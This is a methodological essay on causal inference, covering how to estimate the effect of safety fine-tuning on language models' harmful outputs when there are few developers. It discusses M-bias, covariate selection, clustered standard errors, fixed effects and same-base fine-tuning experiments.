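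The 0.44 measures the link between caution and users, not the error in the estimated effect of safety fine-tuning. As in the linear model, weak outer arrows in the M make the bias smaller. Suppose 80% of cautious developers and 20% of careless ones do heavy fine-tuning. Suppose also that 60% of models with risky users and 30% of models with mild users exceed some limit on harmful outputs, regardless of fine-tuning. Then, among the listed developers in the second case, 48% of heavily fine-tuned models and 51% of lightly fine-tuned ones exceed the limit, a false benefit of 3 percentage points.

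Selection can also create a positive association when both factors make inclusion more likely. In an example that Nguyen and colleagues adapt from a 1946 paper by Joseph Berkson, diabetes and gallbladder inflammation are unrelated in a population of 10 million. Among hospital patients, 4.9% of those with diabetes have the inflammation, compared with 3.3% of those without diabetes. Having both conditions raises the chance of being in the hospital sample by more than the product of their separate effects.

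### Selection into the treatment

Researchers also use "selection" for a problem that has nothing to do with who enters the sample. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines work by Anson Ho and colleagues, who used data on language models from different years to estimate how quickly training methods were improving. In simplified form, Whitfill's model is

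ln L = ln B − β ln D − γt − βε

where L is the model's prediction error, B is a constant, D is the amount of training data and t is the number of years since a reference date. The term ε is how much better a developer's algorithms are than that year's average. The rate of progress is γ/β. Ho and colleagues' data don't include ε, so their regression leaves it out.

Developers, however, can learn about ε from small experiments before they choose D. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If better algorithms let developers use less data, the estimate is too high. Whitfill finds both plausible. In simulations with the real dataset sizes and years, and a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between ln D and ε gave an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation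 of −0.5 gave 93%.

Whitfill also estimates the size of the actual error. In experiments that kept the algorithms fixed, β was about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Dividing γ by the smaller number makes progress look about nine times as fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

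Selection alone would have to be very strong to explain a ninefold error. In the simplified model, a fall from 0.37 to 0.04 requires that a developer with twice as much data as another in the same year typically has algorithms only 54% as efficient. Some developers may use more data to make up for weak algorithms, but it is hard to believe that this explains nearly all of the variation in data.

In the terms used here, ε is a confounder, since it affects both the amount of data and the prediction error. A sample of every model ever trained would have the same bias. Estimates of the effect of safety fine-tuning could be confounded in the same way, if developers fine-tune a model more heavily after it does badly in early tests that outsiders never see. A comparison would then understate the benefit of fine-tuning.

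### Recording, weighting and narrowing

An analyst can first record which models could have entered the sample, what checks each had to pass, and when. Public lists of retired models help, but the number of variants that a developer tested and never released is usually unknown.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, offer a method that doesn't require that number. They calculate how many hidden variants there could be for a published lead over another model to remain statistically significant. The answer depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated, because near-copies give a developer few extra chances of a lucky score. In one illustration, if every pair of variants has a correlation of at least 0.56, the lead remains significant with up to 17 hidden variants, but not with the 27 that Meta tested.

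They also checked 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a separate ranking based on fixed benchmarks. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to be significant even assuming there were no hidden variants, so private testing matters mainly for the few leads that are large enough to be significant. The method tests whether a developer has any variant that beats the competitor, so it can't show how much of the lead came from safety fine-tuning.

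The analyst can also weight each case by one divided by its chance of inclusion. In the second register example, the 80 listed cautious developers with risky users get a weight of 1.25 each, and the 20 careless developers with mild users get a weight of 5. Each of the four kinds then counts as 100 developers again, and the association between caution and risky users disappears. But the analyst has to know the chances of inclusion, which here depend on the two factors that nobody measured. Weighting also can't correct for cases that had no chance of entering the sample. If every developer withholds models with more than 3 harmful outputs per 1,000 conversations, no published model can represent the missing ones.

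The remaining option is to narrow the claim to the models in the sample. This is enough to make a descriptive claim accurate. In the register example, the listed developers' heavily fine-tuned models did exceed the limit less often. A causal claim would still be wrong, even about the listed developers alone, because the comparison shows a benefit of 3 percentage points although fine-tuning had no effect on their models either.

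## Choosing what to adjust for

After choosing the sample, the analyst has to decide which recorded covariates to adjust for. Statisticians have defended four rules, which differ on whether to adjust for covariates like the incident count for a developer's previous model.

### Four rules

Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum, the statisticians who introduced propensity scores, advise adjusting for every recorded pre-treatment covariate. Their ideal is the randomised experiment, in which random assignment balances all pre-treatment variables on average. Rubin (2008) argued that researchers should design observational studies to approximate such experiments, without looking at the final outcomes. Balancing every recorded covariate is the closest an analyst can get. Rosenbaum wrote in a 2002 textbook that there is "little or no reason to avoid adjustment for a true covariate", meaning a variable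 that describes subjects before treatment (quoted in Pearl 2009, *Resolution is Fast Approaching*).

Judea Pearl, Ian Shrier and Arvid Sjölander object that this advice fails in an M-structure, where the comparison without adjustment is already correct. Under their rule, the analyst draws the graph first and adjusts only for a set of covariates that closes every back-door path and contains no effect of the treatment. In an exact M-structure, that set is empty. The rule gives the right answer whenever the graph is right, but the analyst has to know how the covariates affect one another as well as how they affect T and Y.

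VanderWeele and Shpitser (2011), in *A new criterion for confounder selection*, proposed a criterion that requires knowing only whether each pre-treatment covariate is a cause of the treatment or the outcome. The analyst adjusts for every covariate that is a cause of either. If some set of the measured covariates closes all the back-door paths, the set chosen this way does too.

In *Principles of confounder selection*, VanderWeele (2019) later made two amendments. The analyst should leave out a covariate known to be related to the outcome only through the treatment, because adjusting for it can amplify bias from other sources, and should include a proxy for an unmeasured common cause of treatment and outcome. VanderWeele warns that a covariate can instead be a proxy for both a cause of the treatment alone and a separate cause of the outcome alone, which would make it the middle variable in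 an M-structure.

Ding and Miratrix adjust by default and add a sensitivity analysis, putting plausible arrow strengths into their bias formulas. In their reply to Pearl, they agreed that researchers should check for near-deterministic effects and an unfavourable combination of signs, the two situations in which adjusting is most likely to do harm.

Thoemmes accepts that adjusting for everything would often reduce bias, but objects that analysts would never know whether it had done so in their own study. He and his colleagues once spent many hours drawing a graph for a study of whether chronic pain causes depression, and then adjusted for every pre-treatment covariate anyway. He still thought the time was well spent, because the graph could have shown them a covariate to leave out.

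### Seat belts, smoking and lung cancer

In 2007, Rubin published a paper in *Statistics in Medicine* recommending propensity scores, which estimate each subject's probability of treatment from the covariates. Analysts then compare treated and untreated subjects with similar scores. Critics responded in letters to the journal. Shrier asked whether the method could leave more bias than a crude comparison, and gave the M-structure as an example. Sjölander wrote in *Propensity scores and M‐structures* (2009) that Rubin's reply clarified several points about the method but did not discuss this question. Sjölander answered that the method does induce a bias in the M-structure.

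Pearl gave the same answer in a December 2008 letter. Matching on the propensity score balances the measured covariates, but it can unbalance unmeasured factors that didn't distort the crude comparison.

Rubin rejected the argument in the letters. Pearl (2009), in *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, quotes him as calling it "nonscientific ad hockery" to leave out an observed covariate. Rubin also considered M-bias as rare as a cone balanced on its tip. Pearl granted that a pure M may be rare, but argued that M-structures are common within larger graphs, because any covariate that is merely associated with treatment and outcome may reflect several unmeasured factors. Some of these factors affect the treatment and others affect the outcome.

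Pearl took the seat-belt example from Rubin's work on the US tobacco litigation, where seat-belt use was the first covariate in a table. Seat-belt use affects neither smoking nor lung disease, but it reflects attitudes to social norms and to health. If those attitudes are independent, seat-belt use is the middle variable in an exact M-structure.

Gelman (2009), in *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference*, preferred to adjust for all the pre-treatment predictors he could and then deal with any remaining problems. He guessed that Pearl was thinking of studies in which several biases happen to cancel, so that removing one makes the total worse. But an exact M has no bias until the analyst adjusts, so there are no biases to cancel.

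Gelman (2010) made a stronger objection to exact independence in *Causality and Statistical Learning*, arguing that in social science anything that could plausibly have an effect will not have an effect of exactly zero. If so, an exact M would hardly ever occur.

Pearl conceded in May 2009 that the independence might not hold precisely, but he maintained that adjusting for seat-belt use would still probably create spurious associations and "should be approached with caution". When Gelman wrote about the dispute that July, Pearl replied in the comments with the example of two fair coins and a bell that rings if at least one lands heads. Someone who wants to know whether one coin affects the other should ignore the bell. We know this from how coins and bells work, and Pearl thought we know enough about seat belts to reason the same way.

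Later that month, Gelman and Pearl nearly agreed that some variables don't belong in a propensity score. But Gelman named only intermediate outcomes and variables that affect the outcome solely through the treatment, and did not mention colliders. Pearl listed M-bias in a full Bayesian analysis as an open question.

Gelman is right that two attitudes of one person are unlikely to be exactly independent, and Pearl is right that adjusting remains risky even when they aren't. But whether to adjust for seat-belt use depends on the sizes and signs of the effects. Ding and Miratrix favour adjusting. Income and family background probably affect both attitudes, and both attitudes make people more likely to wear a seat belt, so confounding and M-bias partly cancel.

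Ding and Miratrix have similar doubts about other published examples. Liu and colleagues based their simulations of M-bias on a study of antidepressants and lung cancer, with coronary artery disease as M, depression as U1 and smoking as U2. But depression very likely affects smoking, so U1 and U2 are not independent there either.

The case for adjusting for seat-belt use doesn't apply to the incident count, because caution reduces incidents and risky users increase them. Gelman's exceptions to his own rule are more useful. He accepts exact zeros when a study's design creates them, or when a nonzero value would require someone to base a decision on information they lack. A developer that only releases weights doesn't see most of the requests sent to its models, so it can hardly train the next model in response to them. But users can still see how permissive a model is and choose it for that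 reason. The second exception therefore makes one form of entanglement less likely but doesn't affect the others.

### The incident count under each rule

Suppose the analyst has measured only T, M and Y, where M is the incident count. The rules then give these answers:

| Situation | Adjust for everything pre-treatment | Close the back-door paths | Adjust for causes of T or Y | Adjust by default, check sensitivity |
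| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact M | Adjust | Leave out | Leave out | Adjust |
| Caution and user type share an unmeasured cause | Adjust | No valid set | Unclear | Adjust |
| Developer trains in response to users | Adjust | No valid set | Unclear | Adjust |
| Developer trains in response to incidents | Adjust | No valid set | Adjust | Adjust |

If the causal structure is exactly an M, leaving the count out of the adjustment set is correct. Ding and Miratrix's sensitivity analysis would at least show how much harm adjusting for it could do.

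The answers marked "unclear" come from VanderWeele's amendments. In these situations the count causes neither T nor Y, so an analyst who asked only the two original questions would leave it out. But it carries information about an unmeasured common cause of T and Y, which is a reason to include it. That cause is whatever shapes both caution and user type in one situation, and the users' appetite for risky requests in the other. The count also reflects the developer's caution, so VanderWeele's warning about the M applies too.

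When the developer trains in response to incidents, the count is a cause of T. VanderWeele would not exclude it, because users' tastes connect it to harm by a route other than the treatment. Three of the rules therefore lead to adjustment, but VanderWeele and Shpitser's guarantee holds only if some set of measured covariates closes all the back-door paths, and here none does. With the arrow strengths assumed earlier for this situation, adjusting made the bias slightly larger.

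Measuring more variables can make the choice of rule matter less. If the shared cause is the market a developer serves, and the analyst has recorded it, all four rules select the market as a covariate, but they still differ on whether to add the incident count. If the analyst could measure users' appetite for risky requests perfectly, all the rules would give a correct estimate in each of the four situations, though they would select different covariates.

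### Blocking one arm of the M

Adjusting for the incident count, M, opens the path T ← U1 → M ← U2 → Y. Also adjusting for either U1, the developer's caution, or U2, its users' appetite for risk, closes the path again, because neither is a collider on it. Nobody can measure U1 or U2 directly, but a dataset may contain a proxy for one of them. The developer's published safety policy could serve as a proxy for its caution, and a sample of requests to its previous model could do so for its users' appetite for risk.

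The two stand-ins block different back-door paths. Adjusting for both the incident count and a perfect measure of users' appetite closes the back-door paths in all four situations in the table, and also if incidents affect harm directly. It doesn't close T ← U1 → filters → Y, which exists when cautious developers also filter their models' outputs. A perfect measure of caution would close that path but leave T ← U2 → Y open if the developer trains in response to its users.

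Real stand-ins are imperfect. Let r be the correlation between users' appetite and its stand-in, and suppose that the stand-in's errors are unrelated to everything else. In an exact linear M, the bias after adjusting for both M and the stand-in is

−abcd(1 − r²) / [1 − (ab)² − c²r²]

This formula reduces to the ordinary one for M-bias when r = 0 and equals zero when r = 1. The denominator is different for a stand-in for caution, because holding caution fixed also removes some of the variation in T. The table uses the arrow strengths from the earlier incident example. In the last two columns, risky users also lead to more fine-tuning, with a strength of 0.3. Every estimate also adjusts for the incident count.

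| Correlation of the stand-in with what it represents | Exact M, policy | Exact M, requests | Training in response to users, policy | Training in response to users, requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| 0.5 | 0.108 | 0.096 | 0.233 | 0.191 |
| 0.7 | 0.091 | 0.071 | 0.242 | 0.148 |
| 0.9 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.267 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.303 | 0 |

A mediocre stand-in leaves most of the M-bias in place. At a correlation of 0.7, a stand-in for the requests removes about 40% of the bias, and one for the policy removes about a quarter. An analyst who was sure that the causal structure was exactly an M would do better to leave out the incident count. A stand-in is useful when the analyst has another reason to include the count, for example because the count may have prompted more training.

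Adjusting for a better measure of caution makes the estimate worse when the developer responds to its users. Among equally cautious developers, more of the remaining variation in fine-tuning comes from differences in what users ask for, and those requests also cause harm. Cinelli and colleagues describe this bias amplification for variables that affect the treatment. The requests are therefore the safer stand-in to adjust for, unless the analyst has good reason to think that the developer didn't respond to its users.

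Like the previous model's user mix, the sample of requests can reflect both the developer's caution and its users' tastes. An analyst could reduce this problem by using only each new user's first message, because the model has not yet refused that user anything. A permissive reputation could still have attracted some of those users.

Published policies describe developers' intentions, and two developers with similar policies may carry them out very differently. Nobody appears to have measured how closely such policies reflect caution, so any value of r for them is a guess. If they did reflect it closely, few models with the same policy would differ in their fine-tuning, which would be a serious problem when there are few developers to compare.

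### What the data can show about the graph

An analyst might hope to learn from the data whether the incident count is a confounder or an M-collider. The data on T, M and Y alone can't answer this. Compare two linear graphs in which all variables follow normal distributions with variance 1:

- In an exact M with the strengths used above, one standard deviation more of safety fine-tuning lowers harm by 0.3 standard deviations.
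- In the other graph, M is a confounder that affects T with strength −0.4 and Y with strength 0.30, and the same increase in fine-tuning lowers harm by only 0.18.

Both graphs produce a correlation of −0.4 between T and M, 0.37 between M and Y, and −0.3 between T and Y. These correlations fully describe the data, so even data on a million models would look the same under either graph. Under both graphs, the estimate is −0.3 without adjusting for M and −0.18 after adjusting for it. The unadjusted estimate is correct if the exact M is the true graph, and the adjusted estimate is correct if the other graph is true.

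If fine-tuning had no effect, the two graphs would predict different data. In an exact M-structure, T and Y would be unrelated until the analyst adjusted for M, whereas with a confounder they would normally be related until the analyst adjusted for it. The analyst can't rely on this difference to choose between the graphs, because the effect of fine-tuning is what they are trying to estimate.

A fourth variable can make a test possible. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Local Learning for Covariate Selection in Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation*, build on a rule that Entner and colleagues published in 2013. Let Z be the set of covariates under consideration, which may be empty, and let S be another pre-treatment variable. Z is a valid set to adjust for if both of these hold:

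- S and Y are associated among cases with the same Z.
- S and Y are not associated among cases with the same Z and the same T.

The rule works because S is then connected to Y only through T. T is a common effect of S and the other influences on fine-tuning, so if a back-door path were still open, comparing cases with the same T would link S to Y through that path.

For example, S could be a shortage of human raters that cut short one developer's safety fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to its caution or its users. In an exact M, the empty set passes the test, but a Z that includes the incident count fails because S is then linked to Y through caution, the count and users' tastes. If the count is a confounder, the count passes and the empty set fails. If caution and users' tastes have an unmeasured shared cause, both sets fail. Li and colleagues point out that such data sometimes can't even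 show whether the treatment has an effect.

The test assumes that all the covariates predate the treatment and that no two effects cancel exactly, which may not hold for developers. It also relies on associations being exactly zero, which Gelman considers implausible in social science unless a study's design makes them so. With only 30 independent developers, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.19, so a link between S and Y could seem to disappear because it is too weak to detect.

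An analyst with stand-ins for both caution and users' appetite can test for entanglement more directly by checking whether the stand-ins are correlated. Suppose the true correlation between caution and appetite is −0.3 and each stand-in has a correlation of 0.7 with what it represents. The stand-ins then have a correlation of only about −0.15 with each other, which is less than one standard error with 30 developers, so finding no correlation would be only weak evidence against entanglement. A clear correlation would be evidence of entanglement, provided that neither factor directly affects the stand-in for the other.

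### A decision procedure

The analyst should choose the covariates before looking at the outcomes, as Rubin advises, so that a preferred result can't influence the choice. The steps are:

1. Set aside every covariate that the safety fine-tuning could have affected.
2. For each remaining covariate, ask whether it affects the fine-tuning, whether it affects harm, and which unmeasured factors lie behind it. Draw the graph.
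3. If some set of measured covariates closes every back-door path, adjust for that set. Treat caution and users' tastes as independent only if there is a specific reason to.
4. If no set does, look for a measure of what users requested before the fine-tuning, and adjust for it together with the doubtful covariate. Use the developer's safety policy as the stand-in only if the developer is unlikely to have trained in response to its users.
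5. If there is no good stand-in, estimate the effect with and without the doubtful covariate. Calculate the bias of each estimate for a range of plausible arrow strengths, with entanglement in both directions, and publish both estimates with these calculations. Two estimates that agree may share the same bias, and when they differ, the true effect need not lie between them.

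## Estimating with few developers

The estimates with and without the doubtful covariate also both contain chance error, the size of which depends mainly on the number of developers. If each developer gives all its models similar safety fine-tuning, counting every model as a separate case exaggerates the evidence, just as counting every conversation does. Such a comparison is a clustered observational study, which *Nonparametric identification of causal effects in clustered observational studies with differential selection* (2022) defines as one in which whole groups are treated or untreated, without random assignment.

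### How much 60 models can show

Suppose an analyst has 60 models, five from each of 12 developers. Six developers fine-tune all their models heavily for safety, and the other six fine-tune all theirs lightly. After adjusting for fine-tuning, the harmful output rates of two models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.6, because the models share data, filters and customers.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the factor by which such a correlation increases the variance of an estimate:

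1 + (m − 1)w

where m is the number of models per developer and w is the correlation. Here the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 60 models are worth 60 / 3.4, or about 18, independent ones. With treatment and outcome scaled to variance 1, as in the bias formulas, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 1/√18, or 0.24.

The correct standard error is twice the M-bias of 0.119 in the incident example and 30 times the 0.008 that results from four arrows of strength 0.3. An analyst who treated the models as independent would report a standard error of 0.13, and an estimated effect of −0.3 would look clearly different from zero. With the correct standard error, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to +0.2.

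These figures are approximate and assume that every pair of models from the same developer is equally correlated, that fine-tuning explains little of the variation in harm, and that the analyst adjusts for nothing else. Adjusting for covariates that describe developers uses up one of the 12 independent pieces of information for each covariate.

Adding models from the same developers barely improves precision. With 50 models from each developer, the 600 models give about as much precision as 20 independent ones, and adding more could not raise that number above 12 / 0.6 = 20. Doubling the number of developers, with five models each, reduces the standard error to 0.17. Reducing it to half the size of the M-bias in the incident example would take about 190 developers.

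Collecting more conversations doesn't solve the problem either. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) notes that when the number of groups is fixed, even unlimited observations per group don't make the usual standard errors for grouped data reliable. Frauen and colleagues point out that if the measurement is biased, for instance because an automated judge prefers long answers, judging more examples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

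The correlation of 0.6 is invented but plausible. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, tested 18 models from six developers for tendencies such as flattering the user. The spread of the developers' averages was 0.84 to 2.09 times the typical spread among one developer's models. With about three models per developer, these ratios imply correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.8, which would give standard errors of 0.19 to 0.26 in the example. Harmful outputs could be more or less correlated than these tendencies. The correlation is also hard to estimate from few groups. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) calls its variance estimates from six models "indicative rather than precise".

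### Standard errors when few developers are treated

The usual remedy is to cluster standard errors by developer, which allows for any correlation among a developer's models. MacKinnon and colleagues advise never clustering more finely than the level at which the treatment varies.

*RefusalBench* (2026) estimates whether models from one developer, Anthropic, refuse biology prompts more often than others, and clusters its standard errors by prompt. They therefore show how much the result might change with other prompts, but not with other models. Clustering by developer wouldn't help, because the treated group contains only one developer. MacKinnon and colleagues say that clustered standard errors can easily be too small by a factor of five in that situation, and *Inference with few treated units* (2025) recommends not reporting them at all.

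No fixed number of developers is enough in every case. MacKinnon and colleagues find that 20 groups (here, developers) can suffice in very favourable cases and 200 can be too few in unfavourable ones. They advise checking results with additional methods when there are 12 or fewer groups, or when six or fewer are treated or untreated. The 60-model example meets both conditions.

In randomisation inference, the analyst relabels which six of the 12 developers did heavy fine-tuning, in all 924 possible ways, and recalculates the estimate each time. The p-value is the share of these estimates that are at least as large as the real one. If only one developer had done heavy fine-tuning, there would be only 12 possible labellings, so the p-value could not fall below 1/12, or about 8%. The test assumes that every assignment was equally likely, which is false if cautious developers choose heavy fine-tuning.

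### A separate intercept for each developer

An analyst can remove stable differences between developers by giving each one its own intercept in the regression, a method called fixed effects:

Y = (developer's intercept) + τT + error

The intercept absorbs everything about a developer that affects harm equally in all its models, so the estimate of τ comes only from comparing models by the same developer. If the developer's caution (U1) is stable, it is the same for all its models, and the path T ← U1 → M ← U2 → Y stays closed even if the analyst adjusts for the incident count. Fixed effects also remove the influence of stable filters and of lasting differences between developers' users.

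However, the method amounts to subtracting each developer's average from its models' values. If a developer's models are all treated or all untreated, T minus the developer's average is zero for each model, and those models contribute nothing to the estimate of τ. In the 60-model example this is true of all 12 developers, so τ cannot be estimated. The comparison lacks overlap, the condition that treated and untreated models both occur at each value of the covariates adjusted for. König and colleagues call this requirement substantially stronger than having both kinds of model somewhere in the sample.

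Now suppose three of the 12 developers do vary their fine-tuning. The numbers are again invented, and the differences are measured in harmful outputs per 1,000 conversations.

| Developers | Heavily fine-tuned models each | Lightly fine-tuned models each | Difference, heavy minus light | Weight in the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to E | 5 | 0 | None | 0 |
| F to I | 0 | 5 | None | 0 |
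| J | 4 | 1 | −2 | 2/7 |
| K | 4 | 1 | −1.5 | 2/7 |
| L | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3/7 |

Each developer's weight is proportional to its number of models multiplied by both the share with heavy fine-tuning and the share with light fine-tuning. Among developers with the same number of models, one with an even split therefore gets the most weight. The estimate is −1, and 45 of the 60 models have no influence on it.

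Ben-Michael, Feller and Keele (2026) point out in *A Weighting Framework for Clusters as Confounders in Observational Studies* that dropping groups without variation changes which population the effect describes. The estimate of −1 describes developers that release both kinds of model, perhaps because they sell to two markets. It may not hold for a developer that fine-tunes everything heavily.

It doesn't describe J, K or L individually either. König and colleagues identify this as a basic tension in studies of public models. Pooling families makes an estimate more precise, but a training choice can have different effects in different families, and estimating each effect separately requires more models per family than are usually available.

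Ben-Michael and colleagues also discuss an alternative named after the economist Yair Mundlak. Instead of adjusting for each developer's identity, the analyst adjusts for its averages, such as its share of heavily fine-tuned models and its average training compute. This can keep developers A to I in the sample, but it assumes that the averages capture everything relevant about a developer, including every aspect of its caution that matters for harm. If each developer heavily fine-tunes either all or none of its models, its share of heavily fine-tuned models is 1 or 0 and matches the treatment exactly, so overlap fails again.

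### Caution that changes over time

Fixed effects can't remove differences that change between a developer's releases, and developers' behaviour seems to be only partly stable. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) put models under social pressure, for example from a user begging for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of 38 models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for those released since mid-2025. But models from different developers also resisted or gave in differently, in ways that release date didn't explain.

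*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found more stability but covered few generations per family. The differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for unwarranted refusals and p = 0.14 for harmful compliance).

If a developer becomes more cautious, it may fine-tune its next model more heavily and also add filters. The difference between its two models then includes the effect of the filters as well as that of the fine-tuning. If the analyst also adjusts for the incident count, changes in caution and in users' tastes can create M-bias even when all the models come from one developer.

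A separate intercept for each release period removes changes that affected all developers equally. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) describes models that also let a shared trend affect each unit differently, but five models per developer are very few for estimating those differences. Adjusting for caution measured at each release can cause post-treatment bias if earlier fine-tuning has changed that caution. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) describes this risk for covariates that vary over time.

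Imai and Kim (2019), in *When Should We Use Unit Fixed Effects Regression Models for Causal Inference*, identify two more assumptions of the method:

- **Past outcomes do not affect the current treatment.** This fails when a developer trains in response to incidents. Suppose a lightly fine-tuned model would normally have 3 harmful outputs per 1,000 conversations but has 4 because a way around its safeguards happened to spread online. The developer responds with heavy fine-tuning, and the next model has 2. The comparison shows a reduction of 2, although fine-tuning caused a reduction of only 1.
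- **Past treatments do not affect the current outcome.** This fails if the previous model's refusals drove away users with risky requests, because the current model then has fewer such users whatever its own training.

### Comparisons that rest on extrapolation

A regression without separate intercepts does give an estimate in the 60-model example, but if the two groups differ too much on a covariate, the estimate depends on an assumption about models that don't exist.

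Suppose the developers that fine-tune heavily had 5, 10 or 15 incidents with their previous models, and their current models produce 1, 1.5 and 2 harmful outputs per 1,000 conversations, respectively. The developers that fine-tune lightly had 25, 30 or 35 incidents, and their current models produce 3, 3.5 and 4. Within each group, each additional incident is associated with 0.1 more harmful outputs per 1,000 conversations. A linear regression extends this slope across the gap from 15 to 25 incidents, so the estimated effect of fine-tuning is zero. Assuming that the number of incidents makes no difference to harm within the gap also fits the data perfectly, but implies that heavy fine-tuning prevents one harmful output per 1,000 conversations.

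*A framework for causal inference* (2020) recommends restricting the estimate to the region where both groups occur, but here there is no such region. An analyst can detect this lack of overlap with a test by Gary King and Langche Zeng, described in *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014). With one covariate, the test checks whether each treated case lies within the range of the untreated cases, and vice versa. With several covariates, it replaces the range with the smallest convex shape that contains the other group, and few real datasets pass.

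Analysts with small samples tend to rely on such assumptions. König and colleagues note that describing the mix of sources in a model's training data can alone take thousands of variables, far more than there are fully documented models. Analysts therefore leave out most variables and assume simple relationships among the rest.

Developers of closed models routinely keep even the number of parameters secret. Researchers use proxies for such details, but these may measure something else. For example, if an analyst has to infer the amount of safety fine-tuning from how often a model refuses, the proxy partly measures the effect of the fine-tuning.

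Two checks show how much an estimate depends on a few developers. The first is a table of treated and untreated models by developer, like the one above. The second is to estimate the effect again without each developer in turn. The estimate changes from −1 to −0.6 without J, to −0.8 without K, and to −1.75 without L. Leaving out any of the other nine developers doesn't change the estimate, because they didn't contribute to it.

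These re-estimates also provide a standard error. MacKinnon and colleagues' formula adds up the squared changes in the estimate, multiplies the sum by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of developers, and takes the square root. Counting only the three developers that contribute, the standard error is 0.71. With so few developers, the 95% interval runs from about −4.1 to +2.1. If the estimate can't be computed without one particular developer, MacKinnon and colleagues advise against believing the original estimate.

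A single model can affect the results as much as a developer can. In Bosnjakovic's tests, leaving out one small Llama model moved Meta from last to third of five developers on two of the tendencies.

### What to report and how to read a disagreement

A reader needs the causal graph, including the arrows assumed to be absent, as well as the estimates with and without each disputed covariate and their biases over a range of arrow strengths. The analyst should also publish the number of developers that contribute to each estimate and the results when each developer is left out in turn. MacKinnon and colleagues consider the number of groups, here developers, even more important to report than the number of observations.

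The earlier estimates were −0.30 without adjusting for the incident count and −0.18 after adjusting for it. For each possible causal structure, the analyst can subtract the implied bias from each estimate. The table uses the arrow strengths from the incident example. In its last row, the count is an ordinary confounder, so the estimate that adjusts for it is correct.

| Causal structure | Effect implied by the unadjusted −0.30 | Effect implied by the adjusted −0.18 |
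| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact M | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Cautious developers have milder users (ρ = −0.3) | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| Cautious developers have riskier users (ρ = +0.3) | −0.42 | −0.36 |
| Risky users prompt more fine-tuning | −0.45 | −0.41 |
| Incidents prompt more fine-tuning | −0.38 | −0.28 |
| Incident count is only a confounder | −0.18 | −0.18 |

If a structure and its arrow strengths are right, the two results in its row should agree except for chance differences. They agree exactly in the first and last rows, which represent the two graphs that data on T, M and Y can't distinguish. In the third and fourth rows, the true effect is larger than either estimate, so the average of the two would be further from the truth than the larger estimate is.

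Twelve developers are too few for the analyst to rule out the rows whose results disagree. If the count is a single number per developer, the gap of 0.12 between the two estimates has a standard error of roughly 0.13. Even the widest disagreement in the table, 0.10, could easily be due to chance.

The implied effects range from −0.18 to −0.45, so fine-tuning reduces harm under every structure in the table. But the chance error in the unadjusted estimate is about 0.5 in either direction, which is larger than any of these effects. With 190 developers, this error would fall to about 0.12, and the choice between causal structures would then be the larger source of uncertainty.

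## Collecting data that breaks the link between developers and users

An analyst who can produce new data, or persuade a developer to, can remove arrows from the causal graph. It then matters much less whether the incident count is a collider or a confounder. With only a dozen developers, choosing covariates better can't make up for the small sample.

### Training copies of one base model

In a same-base experiment, the experimenter gives safety fine-tuning to some copies of a base model, withholds it from others, and tests them all on the same prompts. Because the experimenter chooses which copies get the training, the developer's caution (U1) no longer affects that choice. This removes the arrow U1 → T and all other arrows into T, which eliminates every back-door path, including those that entanglement creates. The copies share their pretraining data and their developer's incident count,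 so there is nothing to adjust for.

Three recent experiments measured how much safety copies of released models lose when fine-tuned on harmless data. They did not measure the effect of safety fine-tuning, but they show how noisy the comparison can be.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained both on two public sets of 14,624 questions and answers that contained no safety-related questions, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They repeated every run with five random seeds. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each checkpoint fulfilled.

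Fine-tuning on these datasets raised that share in every case, but models trained with the same recipe could score quite differently. In the most extreme case, five Llama checkpoints that differed only in their seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. Five draws from a normal distribution typically span about 2.3 standard deviations, so this spread implies a standard deviation of roughly 4 percentage points. With one copy in each group, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 5.5 points, so a real effect of 5 points could easily look like zero or 10. Five copies in each group would cut the standard error to about 2.5 points. The other recipes varied less. Some of the variation also came from randomness in the answers, since the same checkpoint scored differently when retested.

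Fifty of the checkpoints came from training Llama on its own answers to the same questions. These fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests than the checkpoints trained on the original answers, so most of the loss of safety came from the new content rather than from fine-tuning itself. If the control copies get no training, the comparison mixes the effect of the safety examples with the effect of training on any new text, so the control copies should get the same training without the safety examples.

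The effect also varies from model to model. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) compared 357 models. The researchers fine-tuned six small models from three families on 1,000 harmless exchanges in nine languages, with three seeds for each combination. Gemma-3-1B often complied with twice as many unsafe requests afterwards. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed on English requests after training in English, but after training in Portuguese it complied with four times as many unsafe requests in Portuguese. Qwen3-0.6B usually complied with fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning, possibly because the training had damaged it.

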